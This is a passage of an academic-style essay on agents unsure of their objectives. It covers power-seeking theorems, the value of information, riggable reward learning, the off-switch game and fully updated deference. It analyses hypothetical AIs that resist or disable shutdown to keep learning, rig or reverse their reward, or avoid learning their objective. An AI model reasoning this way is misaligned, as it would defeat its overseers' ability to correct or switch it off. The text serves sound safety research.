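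This case also bears on Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky that an agent ignorant of all values can't rule out that searching for them is the worst thing it could do. Suppose the candidate objectives rate whole courses of action, including the search, and every objective has an equally likely opposite. Then the chance that searching is terrible cancels against the chance that it is wonderful, leaving only the benefit of an informed choice afterwards, which is never negative. So an agent with these balanced credences has a reason to search, provided the search can succeed. But Bostrom's agent may not be entitled to balanced credences, because knowing nothing about values is different from knowing that opposite values are equally likely.

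### Predicting an agent and advising it

Suppose an observer watches another agent at the same fork. This agent knows its own utilities, but the observer doesn't. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and three of them lie on the second path, so the observer should expect the agent to go that way with probability 3/4. This is the same number as before, but it is now the probability of a choice, where earlier it was the value of a path. (They agree because the chance that another uniform draw falls below x is x.)

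The observer's prediction differs from the advice for an agent that does not know its own goal when entering the second path reduces utility. The table shows the results for reductions of 0, 0.2 and 0.3.

| What the agent knows about its utilities | Free | Costs 0.2 | Costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows them already | Takes the second path with probability 0.75 | With probability 0.55 | With probability 0.45 |
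| Will learn them before the final choice | Takes it | Takes it | Refuses |
| Will never learn them | Indifferent | Refuses | Refuses |

The observer is equally ignorant in all three rows. At a price of 0.3, the observer should give almost even odds that an agent who knows its goal will pay, while an agent who does not yet know its goal should refuse.

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, similarly distinguish two kinds of power. Goal robust power is the ability to reach a fixed goal when circumstances change. If two travellers take the same bus to the airport, the one with money for a taxi has more of it, because she can still get there if the bus breaks down. Goal agnostic power is the ability to get what one wants when an observer doesn't know what that is, and it depends on the observer's probabilities. An agent unsure of its own objective is in that respect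 its own observer, since it has to judge its position by its own probabilities, but unlike an outside observer it also has to act on that judgment.

An outside observer also has to ask whether the system has a goal at all. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system by how much better one can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it. An observer can therefore have excellent evidence that a system has a goal without knowing whether the goal is to reach something or to avoid it.

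### A theorem about taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) gave one of the first formal results about convergent means in a workshop paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They model a universe made up of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states, and it always follows an optimal strategy.

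Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region and can extract resources there without any lasting loss. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that at least one best strategy does so. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere, every best strategy extracts resources from the region. This remains true if the agent cares about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose from any change to the region.

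Their example is a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or permanently burnt. The agent gets one unit of energy from burning a bit and uses one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but some regions count for more than others. If one region counts for nothing and the other regions have enough 0s to flip, the agent burns everything there except perhaps one bit. If the region does count, the agent still burns some of its bits, but turns others to 1 and leaves at most one 0.

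The agent in this model knows how much each region counts, but an agent that doesn't know has to average over the possibilities. Suppose it has a credence of 0.9 that a region counts for nothing and 0.1 that each 1 there counts for 20, while each 1 elsewhere counts for 1. If it will never find out which is true, it should treat each 1 in the region as counting for 2. It should therefore burn bits elsewhere to set bits in this region to 1, even though the region probably doesn't matter. If it may find out later, it has a further reason not to burn anything in the region, since burning is permanent. The theorem still applies to the averaged objective, but an uncertain agent will seldom be completely indifferent to anything.

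Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that a machine's designers set the weights, so if they give the human region a large weight, the same theorem predicts that the machine will move resources into it. The theorem describes what an agent will do to serve its priorities, but doesn't specify what those priorities are. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other limits. Their agent can work out the best strategy however hard that is. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model represents its survival or its own intelligence only crudely.

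### Counting the ways to assign rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a result about options that doesn't depend on particular resources. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. They define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well an agent starting there could do:

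POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the total discounted reward an agent gets from s if it acts as well as possible. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't affect. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In their example, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. With independent uniform rewards, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. In the right-hand room the agent can settle in whichever of two states is better, so its power there is 2/3, the average of the best of two draws. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can't stay in either for two steps in a row, so its power there is between 1/2 and 2/3 (about 0.61 when γ is 0.5).

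V*(s) uses the best policy for a particular reward function, so the definition assumes that the agent knows its rewards. For an agent that doesn't know its objective, the definition gives the value of a position only if the agent will learn the objective before its next choice. An agent that will never learn it gets 1/2 in every one of these states.

Power also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only possible reward is for being shut down, shutdown is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one distribution by counting the ways to rearrange utilities among outcomes. At the fork with one outcome on one side and three on the other, any four different utilities can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest utility is on the side with three outcomes.

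Their theorems extend this count. Suppose the possible futures from one state include a relabelled copy of the possible futures from another. Then, for any distribution of rewards, at least as many of its rearrangements give the first state more power than the second as give it less. Similarly, if two actions lead to parts of the environment that the agent can't otherwise reach, and the first part contains a copy of the second, then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second across rearrangements. In the example, this favours the right-hand room over the left, and either room over shutdown.

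Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we can't infer from such counts what a given agent will do. An agent that values shutdown at 3, both states in the left-hand room at 2 and both in the right-hand room at 1 will shut itself down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, the resulting agent would go right, but the original agent still acts on its own values.

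The same is true of an uncertain agent. As Thorstad points out, its credences already contain all its uncertainty about reward, so once it has maximized expected reward it has no further reason to worry about rearrangements. The captain, for example, has lopsided credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and should use them without asking how many rearranged captains would refuel. The count matters to an agent's own choice only if its credences are symmetric, and then it can calculate the value of each option directly.

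### Power without a complete ranking

Christian Tarsney proves more general results in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about. Utility no longer has to be a discounted sum of rewards and can be any function over final outcomes. The random draw of a utility function must be symmetric and almost surely not flat. It must also be regular, which means that it rules out no region of possible utilities in advance. The agent knows the function it has drawn and expects to keep it.

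There are several ways for one position to offer more than another. The table gives Tarsney's results for an agent choosing between two positions.

| The lotteries available in the first position | How the random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Include all those in the second, and more | More likely to choose the first |
| Include all those in the second, with room to spare in every direction | Almost certain to choose the first |
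| Include a relabelled copy of those in the second, and more | At least as likely to choose the first |
| Include a relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | More likely to choose the first |

The third row is weaker than one might expect. Suppose the second position gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while the first offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. Swapping the labels A and B turns the second position's lottery into the first of these two, so the first position offers a relabelled copy and another lottery besides. But both of its lotteries make A less likely and B more likely than the second position does. An agent that prefers B will therefore choose the first position, and an agent that prefers A will choose the second. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery does not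 make the first position more likely to be chosen.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. In one position, the agent can veto an outcome and then gets one of the other two at random. In another, it can favour one outcome, which then has a probability of 3/5, while the others have 1/5 each. An agent that is easy to please rates two outcomes at 1 and one at 0, so it expects 1 from the veto and 4/5 from the favour. An agent that is hard to please rates one outcome at 1 and two at 0, so it expects 1/2 from the veto and 3/5 from the favour. Symmetry and regularity allow either kind of agent to be far more common, so they can't determine which position is more powerful.

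An agent that doesn't know its own objective faces the same question if it will learn the objective after choosing a position. A captain who expects to be ordered to avoid one port should want the veto, while one who expects to be ordered to go to a particular port should want the favour. If utilities are independent and uniform, the veto is slightly better, with an expected utility of 0.625 compared with 0.6, but another distribution could easily reverse this.

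Under Tarsney's assumptions, an agent gains nothing from extra options if it treats its own objective as a random draw and can never learn more about it. The draw is symmetric, so every outcome has the same expected utility, even though hardly any of the possible utility functions assign every outcome the same utility. Even absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is worth no more to this agent than a single outcome it didn't choose. Almost all of Tarsney's random agents would want such power, because they know their own objectives.

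### Which goals to count

Every result so far depends on what counts as a separate outcome. Thorstad illustrates this by replacing the single shutdown state in the example from Turner and colleagues with Dreamland, a large network of states. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely within it but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything in the two rooms, so the theorem favours entering it. Yet its states could be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

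Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers could make machines safe by giving them a Dreamland to enter. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike. That seems right, but it means that we can't treat rewards as freely rearrangeable among states, and the prediction that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that assumption. Dreamland raises the same problem as the three berths in one harbour, on a larger scale. An agent considering its own options can deal with this problem by checking whether the options differ in value under any candidate objective.

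*Instrumental Divergence*, by Gallow, uses a different distribution and reaches more sceptical conclusions. His agent, Sia, is superintelligent and has desires that assign a number to every way the world could be. He assumes that every world has the same expected value for her, that her desires are as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it, and that how much she values one world is independent of how much she values the others. For a choice between two single acts, Gallow proves that neither is more likely than the other to be the one she prefers. This follows from the mirror-image argument, because his assumptions make any set of desires exactly as likely as its opposite, and whenever one favours the first act, the other favours the second.

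This is consistent with the theorems about options, because a result about pairs of individual acts does not settle whether most of the best plans begin the same way. At the fork, the lone outcome is as likely to beat any particular one of the three as to lose to it, but the best of the four is among the three with probability 3/4.

With three or more acts, Gallow does find some biases. If Sia's desires for different worlds follow the same bell curve, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act is certain to lead to a single world, while another is equally likely to lead to any of four. The second act's expected utility averages over four independent desires, so it varies only half as much from one set of desires to another. The certain act is therefore more likely to rank best, and also more likely to rank worst. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's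 illustrations, Sia chooses the three acts with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also finds a bias towards preserving one's desires and one towards acts that allow more choices later, but none towards survival, resources or better technology as such.

In an online reply about a draft of the paper, Gallow explained that having more choices later affects Sia in two ways. More plans begin with an act that opens up choices, which makes her more likely to take it. But such an act also leaves more to chance, which makes her less likely to take it. He had no idea which effect would be stronger in the decision a commenter had asked about. At the fork, nothing is left to chance once the agent has a plan, so only the number of plans matters.

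Gallow's results also differ from Tarsney's because the two describe outcomes differently. In what Gallow calls a grand world, an outcome includes the act that led to it, because Sia might care about that too. She might, for example, prefer not knowing what the future will bring. If outcomes are that detailed, two acts never share one, and the lotteries available after one act can't include those available after another. The first two rows of Tarsney's table then never apply. Such detailed outcomes make sense for an agent about which we know nothing. But a captain knows that admiralties mostly care where a ship ends up, and so can treat arriving in the north as the same outcome however the ship got there.

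Gallow invites critics of his distribution to propose a better one, but it is hard to see why any symmetric distribution would be right for predicting what machines will do. Thorstad complains that such distributions ignore the people who design the machines. His example is someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the true moral values among these options would favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect an agent with ordinary moral motivation to harm her. The objection is weaker against an agent's reasoning about itself, because there the distribution only has to express what the agent believes. But most agents will have some evidence about their objective, and they should use it.

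### Having options and seeking power

The theorems show at most that certain positions would be good to be in. Gallow distinguishes this from the claim that an agent will try to reach them. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take, and he might fail. He rejects the reply that a superintelligence would face only small drawbacks, because a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about its desires.

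A larger menu can have drawbacks even after the agent has acquired it. Gallow mentions the effort of deliberating and the resentment of people with fewer choices. Kreps's condition that larger menus are never worse leaves these out, as does the fork. The drawbacks also depend on the objective. Levinstein and Rushing point out that being President of the United States makes many goals easier to achieve, but would interfere with playing professional baseball or avoiding the press.

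Thorstad distinguishes a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but their theorems don't establish this. They define power as an agent's ability to get what it wants, and an agent that wants to save whales can gain power in this sense without disempowering anyone. Taking control from people could even reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents for it to interact with. Tarsney thinks the theorems may predict little in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. He expects them to be more informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

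Seizing options can make it harder for an agent to learn its own objective, which gives it another reason for caution. Suppose a captain has three options and a 0.8 chance of learning the order in time. On the uniform model, this position is worth 0.5 + 0.8/4 = 0.7. If the captain mutinied and took the fleet, he would have nine options, but the admiralty would stop answering his questions and his chance of learning the order would fall to 0.4. His position would then be worth 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.66. With a 0.4 chance of learning the order, no number of options would raise the value to 0.7.

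## Finding out the objective before acting

A captain can sometimes pay for a better chance of learning the order. Suppose a clerk offers to open the envelope before the ship has to move. The captain can then take the best action for the order inside, which is worth 100 whatever the order is. Without the clerk, the best action is to refuel and wait, which is worth 76, so the captain should pay up to 24 for the clerk's help.

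Those 24 points are the value of reading the order now instead of later, because a captain who refuels will also read it eventually. If the envelope were about to fall overboard, the best action without reading the order would be worth only 50, and reading it first would add another 50.

### Good's theorem

If the clerk charges nothing, the captain can't expect to lose by accepting. Good proved this for evidence in general in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide than one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes similar earlier answers, one published by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and others by Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage.

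When an agent learns its whole objective, the average of the largest values is never below the largest average, and the theorem extends this to any observation. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the possible results, then

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxₐ EU(a | Eₖ) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(a | Eₖ)

The value of observing before choosing is at least as high as the value of choosing without observing, because an informed agent can always do what it would have done anyway. The two values are equal if the same action would be best whatever the result.

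The captain can use this to price a partial answer. Suppose the clerk will answer only one question about the order.

| What the clerk reveals | Expected value | Most the captain should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the order is to guard the harbour | 76 | 0 |
| Whether the order is to go south | 85 | 9 |
| Whether the order is to go north | 91 | 15 |
| The order itself | 100 | 24 |

If the clerk rules out the harbour, the captain's credence in the northern order rises to 0.625. Sailing north is then worth 62.5 and refuelling is worth 70, so the captain refuels, as he would if the clerk confirmed the harbour order. The answer can't change the captain's choice, so it is worth nothing. Asking about the north is more useful. Half the time the answer is yes, and the captain sails north, which is worth 100. Otherwise the captain refuels, which is worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 100 = 82. The average of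 100 and 82 is 91.

The theorem has exceptions. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz points out that the proof assumes learning a fact doesn't change how good the actions are. Someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography may sensibly refuse to hear who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the novel. Other people may also respond to what an agent has learned, as an enemy might if a spy saw the captain open the envelope.

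*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers an agent that has a range of credences instead of precise ones and judges each plan by its worst expected value across that range. Free information can make this agent worse off if it has to act on the information, but not if it can choose a plan that ignores it.

### Refining one's values

The captain is unsure about a fact that somebody could look up. Alice, who is choosing between a meal and a gift to charity, may have to think about her values instead. London and Mohseni prove a similar theorem for this case. They model refinement as splitting a coarse action into finer ones that the agent had not distinguished. For example, Alice might start with "give the £20 away" and then separate giving it for bed nets from giving it to a food bank.

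Before she reflects, Alice doesn't know how she will rate the two versions, but she has credences about it. London and Mohseni require those credences to agree with her present rating of the coarse action:

U₀(A) = E[ q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂ ]

Here U₀(A) is how much Alice values giving now, u₁ and u₂ are the values she will put on the two versions after reflection, and q is the probability she will then assign to the first version if she gives at all. This is their refinement reflection principle. It means that Alice can't expect reflection to make giving look better or worse on average. She must also think there is some chance that the two versions will differ in value.

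Under these conditions, refining the action that currently looks best strictly increases expected utility. Suppose Alice values the meal at 9 and giving at 10. She expects reflection to show that one charity is worth 14 and the other 6, but she doesn't know which. If she gives without reflecting, she is equally likely to pick either, so giving is worth 10 on average. If she reflects first, she can choose the charity worth 14, so she expects to gain 4.

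Splitting an action into finer ones helps only if you can choose between them. A captain can split "sail north" into sailing north in fair weather and sailing north in a storm, but can't choose between the two because captains don't control the weather.

A harder problem is that the two conditions also allow changes that aren't improvements. Suppose Alice takes a drug that makes her rate one charity, picked at random, at 14 and the other at 6. Her expected rating of giving is still 10 and the two versions differ, so the theorem again predicts a gain of 4. But by her present values, she has gained nothing. London and Mohseni intend refinement to mean specifying existing commitments more precisely, which excludes the drug. The two conditions don't include that restriction, so an agent can rely on the theorem only if it has reason to trust its later values as a guide to what it cares about.

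Reflection also takes time. If each round's delay loses the same amount of value and successive rounds bring smaller gains, the agent should continue until the next expected gain is less than that loss. If Alice expects gains of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and loses 0.8 a round, she should stop after three rounds, for an expected net gain of 7 − 2.4 = 4.6.

Refinement might even remove the need for a common scale. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may find a way of telling the truth that is both more honest and more compassionate than keeping quiet. London and Mohseni prove that this has a positive probability if the agent's credences do not rule it out, but that probability could be tiny.

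### Refinement among rivals

Good's guarantee can fail in games, because an opponent may respond to what a player knows. London and Mohseni argue that players can still benefit from refining their values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. If they treat the orange as a single thing to divide, each can gain only at the other's expense. On reflection, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they value.

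London and Mohseni's first result for such settings concerns games with two players and two actions each, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. One player splits an action into two versions. Each version's payoffs may differ from those of the original action but must match them on average, and the players must think it possible that a change will help or harm them both. The paper proves that the expected total payoff then rises above zero at the equilibrium with the highest total. When both players prefer the same version, they drop the worse one, which removes some bad outcomes without removing the good ones.

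This result is about the players' total payoff, so the player who refines may end up worse off. It also assumes that the players share the same beliefs about the refinement and reach the best equilibrium. The proof also assumes that changes in the two players' payoffs are not negatively correlated, which the theorem's statement does not require. The result doesn't apply to chess or poker, because in those games one side's gain is always the other's loss.

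A second result is that refinement can benefit both sides of a bargain. In the model, two people divide a resource so as to maximize the product of their gains, a rule due to John Nash. Through refinement, they learn that the resource has two parts, which they can divide separately. Each expects to do better if there is some chance that they weight the parts differently. For example, suppose the resource is an orange, and half of it was worth half as much as the whole to each person. If one cares only about the seeds and the other only about the rind, each can take all of the part they want, and both payoffs double.

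The proof assumes that Nash's rule never gives anyone less when new divisions become possible, which is not true in general. Suppose the best division gives each side 0.75, for a product of about 0.56. If refinement adds a division worth 1 to one side and 0.7 to the other, the product rises to 0.7, so the rule selects that division and the second side falls from 0.75 to 0.7. Both sides still gain in expectation if they are interchangeable beforehand and the two parts are equally valuable, but a particular negotiator may still end up worse off for having mentioned the rind.

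### Cake or death

If an agent's objective depends on the answer it receives, the agent can gain by influencing that answer, as the delivery drone does when it lures its customer home.

*Cake or death* describes an agent that is evenly split between two utility functions. One awards a point for every cake the agent gives somebody, and the other a point for every death it causes. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which utility function is correct without losing any utility. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will get 1 point from a cake or 3 from deaths, depending on the answer, for an average of 2, so it should ask.

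An agent that judges its later actions by its present values reaches the opposite conclusion. It currently values one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to produce either, so it expects a value of 1. It expects 1.5 if it doesn't ask, so it avoids learning its objective.

Using the later values to judge later actions corrects this mistake but allows another. Suppose the agent works out that the programmer would say "cake", so asking is worth 1. If the agent's credences change only when it hears the answer, not when it predicts it, then not asking is still worth 1.5. The agent therefore chooses not to ask, because not knowing the answer leaves it with an objective that is easier to satisfy. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have wanted to ask.

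*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows that an agent can have a reason to avoid learning about its objective even if it can't change its expected credence in any objective. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that its objective is to produce cakes and 0.5 that it is to produce deaths. It can produce three of one or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects to choose the easier one, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable source then offers to reveal that the correct objective is the harder one. Hearing this would leave both credences at 0.5 but reduce the expected score to 1, so the agent would rather not listen.

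Armstrong proposes requiring that no action change the agent's expected credence given any fact. For example, if causing death is the easy option, the agent's expected credence in the death objective must be the same whether or not it listens. He concedes that this requirement may be too strong to be useful, and it isn't clear how to build such an agent. A commenter on *cake or death* suggests including in each possible world what the programmer would say if asked. An agent that can predict the answer then already knows which kind of world it is in, so it gains nothing by not asking.

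Armstrong also describes a design that removes the incentive by compensating the agent. When its objective changes from u to v, its new utility function is

v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change)

The last two terms are constants. If the agent expects 10 under its old objective and 3 under the new one, it receives a bonus of 7, so it expects 10 either way. If it expects 50 under the new objective, it receives a penalty of 40, again leaving it with 10. It therefore has no reason to encourage or prevent the change.

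But a captain built like this would pay the clerk nothing, because learning the order would have no value in advance. Such an agent would also give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain under its present objective, and it might not protect the mechanism that updates its values.

### Asking a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives precise definitions of learning that an agent can and can't influence. In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on a parent's advice. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the advice is banking, and 1 if it is medicine. The child may ask either parent, and the first answer determines the career.

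If both parents would give the same answer, it does not matter which one the child asks. The learning process is then uninfluenceable, meaning that the objective depends only on facts about the environment. If the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the objective by deciding whom to ask. This process is riggable because the child's actions change the expected objective.

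In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child then can't change the expected objective, so the process is unriggable, but the child still influences the actual objective whenever the parents disagree.

A riggable process can lead an agent to do worse by every objective it is considering. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point it would get after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent learning by an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of this kind, while any riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

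Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose an agent is meant to try to win a game of chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can reverse its reward so that it will be rewarded if the other side wins. The process is unriggable because the probability is still one half that the agent will be rewarded for a white win and one half that it will be rewarded for a black win. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its reward.

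Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example in a small grid world. The agent starts near some money, a stethoscope and the father, with the mother further away, and each step costs 0.1. A standard agent gives each career a probability of one half until it hears an answer, then adopts that answer. The other agent treats what the mother would say as a fact to discover. The researchers take her answer as correct, and the table gives each agent's expected reward by that standard.

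| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its correct reward | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
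| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother would say, but has to walk over and hear it before the answer counts. In the second row, it knows that it would learn to want the stethoscope if it asked, so it avoids asking.

The second agent uses a general remedy, which is to define the objective by what would have happened under some fixed course of action. Suppose an agent has to maximize whatever people would have written in an envelope had they never switched the agent on. It could still swap the contents, as a captain might swap the order, but doing so would tell it nothing about what people would have written. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers must then settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". A learning process that people can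 modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### The off-switch game

An agent may also leave the decision to somebody who knows the objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to maximize a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

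Suppose the robot has credence 0.6 that the action is worth +10 and 0.4 that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the action is good and chooses correctly, deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot should leave its off switch working and let the person decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and strictly better if the action could be either good or bad. As in Good's theorem, the person's decision gives the robot information about whether the action is worthwhile.

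If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2 when e is 0.4, and above that the robot does better to act at once. The threshold equals the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. If its credence that the action is good is 0.99, it should defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring, and loses if the person might make a mistake.

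Ignoring the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also consider people who err mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is then

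Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is how quickly that probability rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the person responds to the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides were random.

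Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee this.

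### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the objective only from the person's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Suppose the person errs with probability 0.1, so deferring is worth 5. If the robot could study the person's other choices until its own probability of error was 0.05, deciding for itself would be worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5.

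Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised the problem of fully updated deference as an objection to researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, who hoped that uncertainty about human preferences would make machines accept correction. The Berkeley researchers call models with this kind of uncertainty, such as the off-switch game, assistance games.

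*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI rules out blue and considers the other two equally likely. If it picks one of them, it expects half of the best possible result. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will go on to pursue what they really want. The AI should accept this if it expects their efforts to achieve more than half of the best possible result by its own standard.

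But the AI can also stay on, find out which remaining theory of its objective is right, and then make exactly what that theory calls for. By its own standard this is even better, so it has a reason to resist being switched off now. The AI's uncertainty about colours doesn't protect people if they want something else entirely, such as a world that isn't filled with office supplies.

Making the objective harder to learn doesn't solve the problem. The robot defers to people because their choices carry information about the objective, and it could use that information itself. If their choices carried none, it would have no reason to defer.

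Stuart Russell, founder of the Berkeley centre and co-author of the off-switch paper, replied that an uncertain AI will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Staying on to observe might itself do harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, so the AI should let people veto that too. Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop investigating when it no longer expects useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can foresee this from the start. Russell's argument works if people judge the action better than the AI can, but fails if the AI expects to become the better judge by its own standard, as in the example with error rates of 0.1 and 0.05.

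Russell's more important reply is that the AI in the paperclip example assigns zero probability to what people really want, and a sensible designer wouldn't build an AI that way. He argues that even if the AI's credences exclude the exact truth, they may include something only 0.1 per cent different. People would then get at least 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. That is reassuring if the 0.1 per cent measures the difference in results. But a utility function that matches people's values on nearly every item can still lead to a terrible result if it leaves out something essential, such as breathable air.

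Yudkowsky thinks that any learning rule people can currently write down would lead an AI to an objective far from human values. He accepts that a perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to switch off, but that AI would still not let anyone correct the rule. The forum post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* likewise argues that an AI would resist changes to its meta-utility function, much as an AI with a known objective resists changes to that objective.

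The two sides mainly disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. If this can't happen, losing the incentive to defer does little harm, because the AI stops deferring only when it knows what people want. Otherwise, uncertainty about the objective protects people only while the AI expects to learn more by leaving them in control than it could without doing so. After that, designers who want it to accept correction need another mechanism, such as Armstrong's compensation scheme, despite its drawbacks.

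## Objectives known only by a description

Suppose the clerk opens the envelope and finds an instruction to do whatever a certain retired admiral would recommend after a thousand years of study. The captain now has the full text of his orders and still doesn't know where to sail. He couldn't find out from any further document, because nobody can carry out the study.

An objective known only by a description is an extreme case of indirect specification. Bostrom's term for giving an AI its values indirectly is "indirect normativity". The reference entry *Indirect normativity* describes this as specifying values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The agent has to act on whatever it can infer from the description.

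### Christiano's 2012 definition

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed what he believed was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The definition starts with scans of one person's brain. H is the model of that brain that an exhaustive search would find to explain the scans, and T is an imaginary computer with unlimited power. The definition gives the simulated person access to T and as much time to think as they like. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, the LessWrong discussion of the proposal, Christiano expects them to begin by making their surroundings pleasant and creating colleagues, perhaps from copies of themselves. Eventually they output a number, U, which is the AI's utility. The AI chooses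 the action a with the highest expected utility, E[U | a].

An AI can affect the result of a fixed computation because the deliberators can simulate the AI and its world. They can watch what the AI does, and even how it reasons about them, and set the resulting number accordingly.

If the simulated person starts a calculation that never ends, U is undefined. Christiano could have limited each calculation to, say, a million years, but he wanted the deliberators to be able to run calculations of any length, so he accepted that no safeguard could be complete. One commenter suggested setting a limit but letting T determine in a single step whether any given program will halt, although this would make U harder for the AI to reason about.

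### Inferring the answer without computing it

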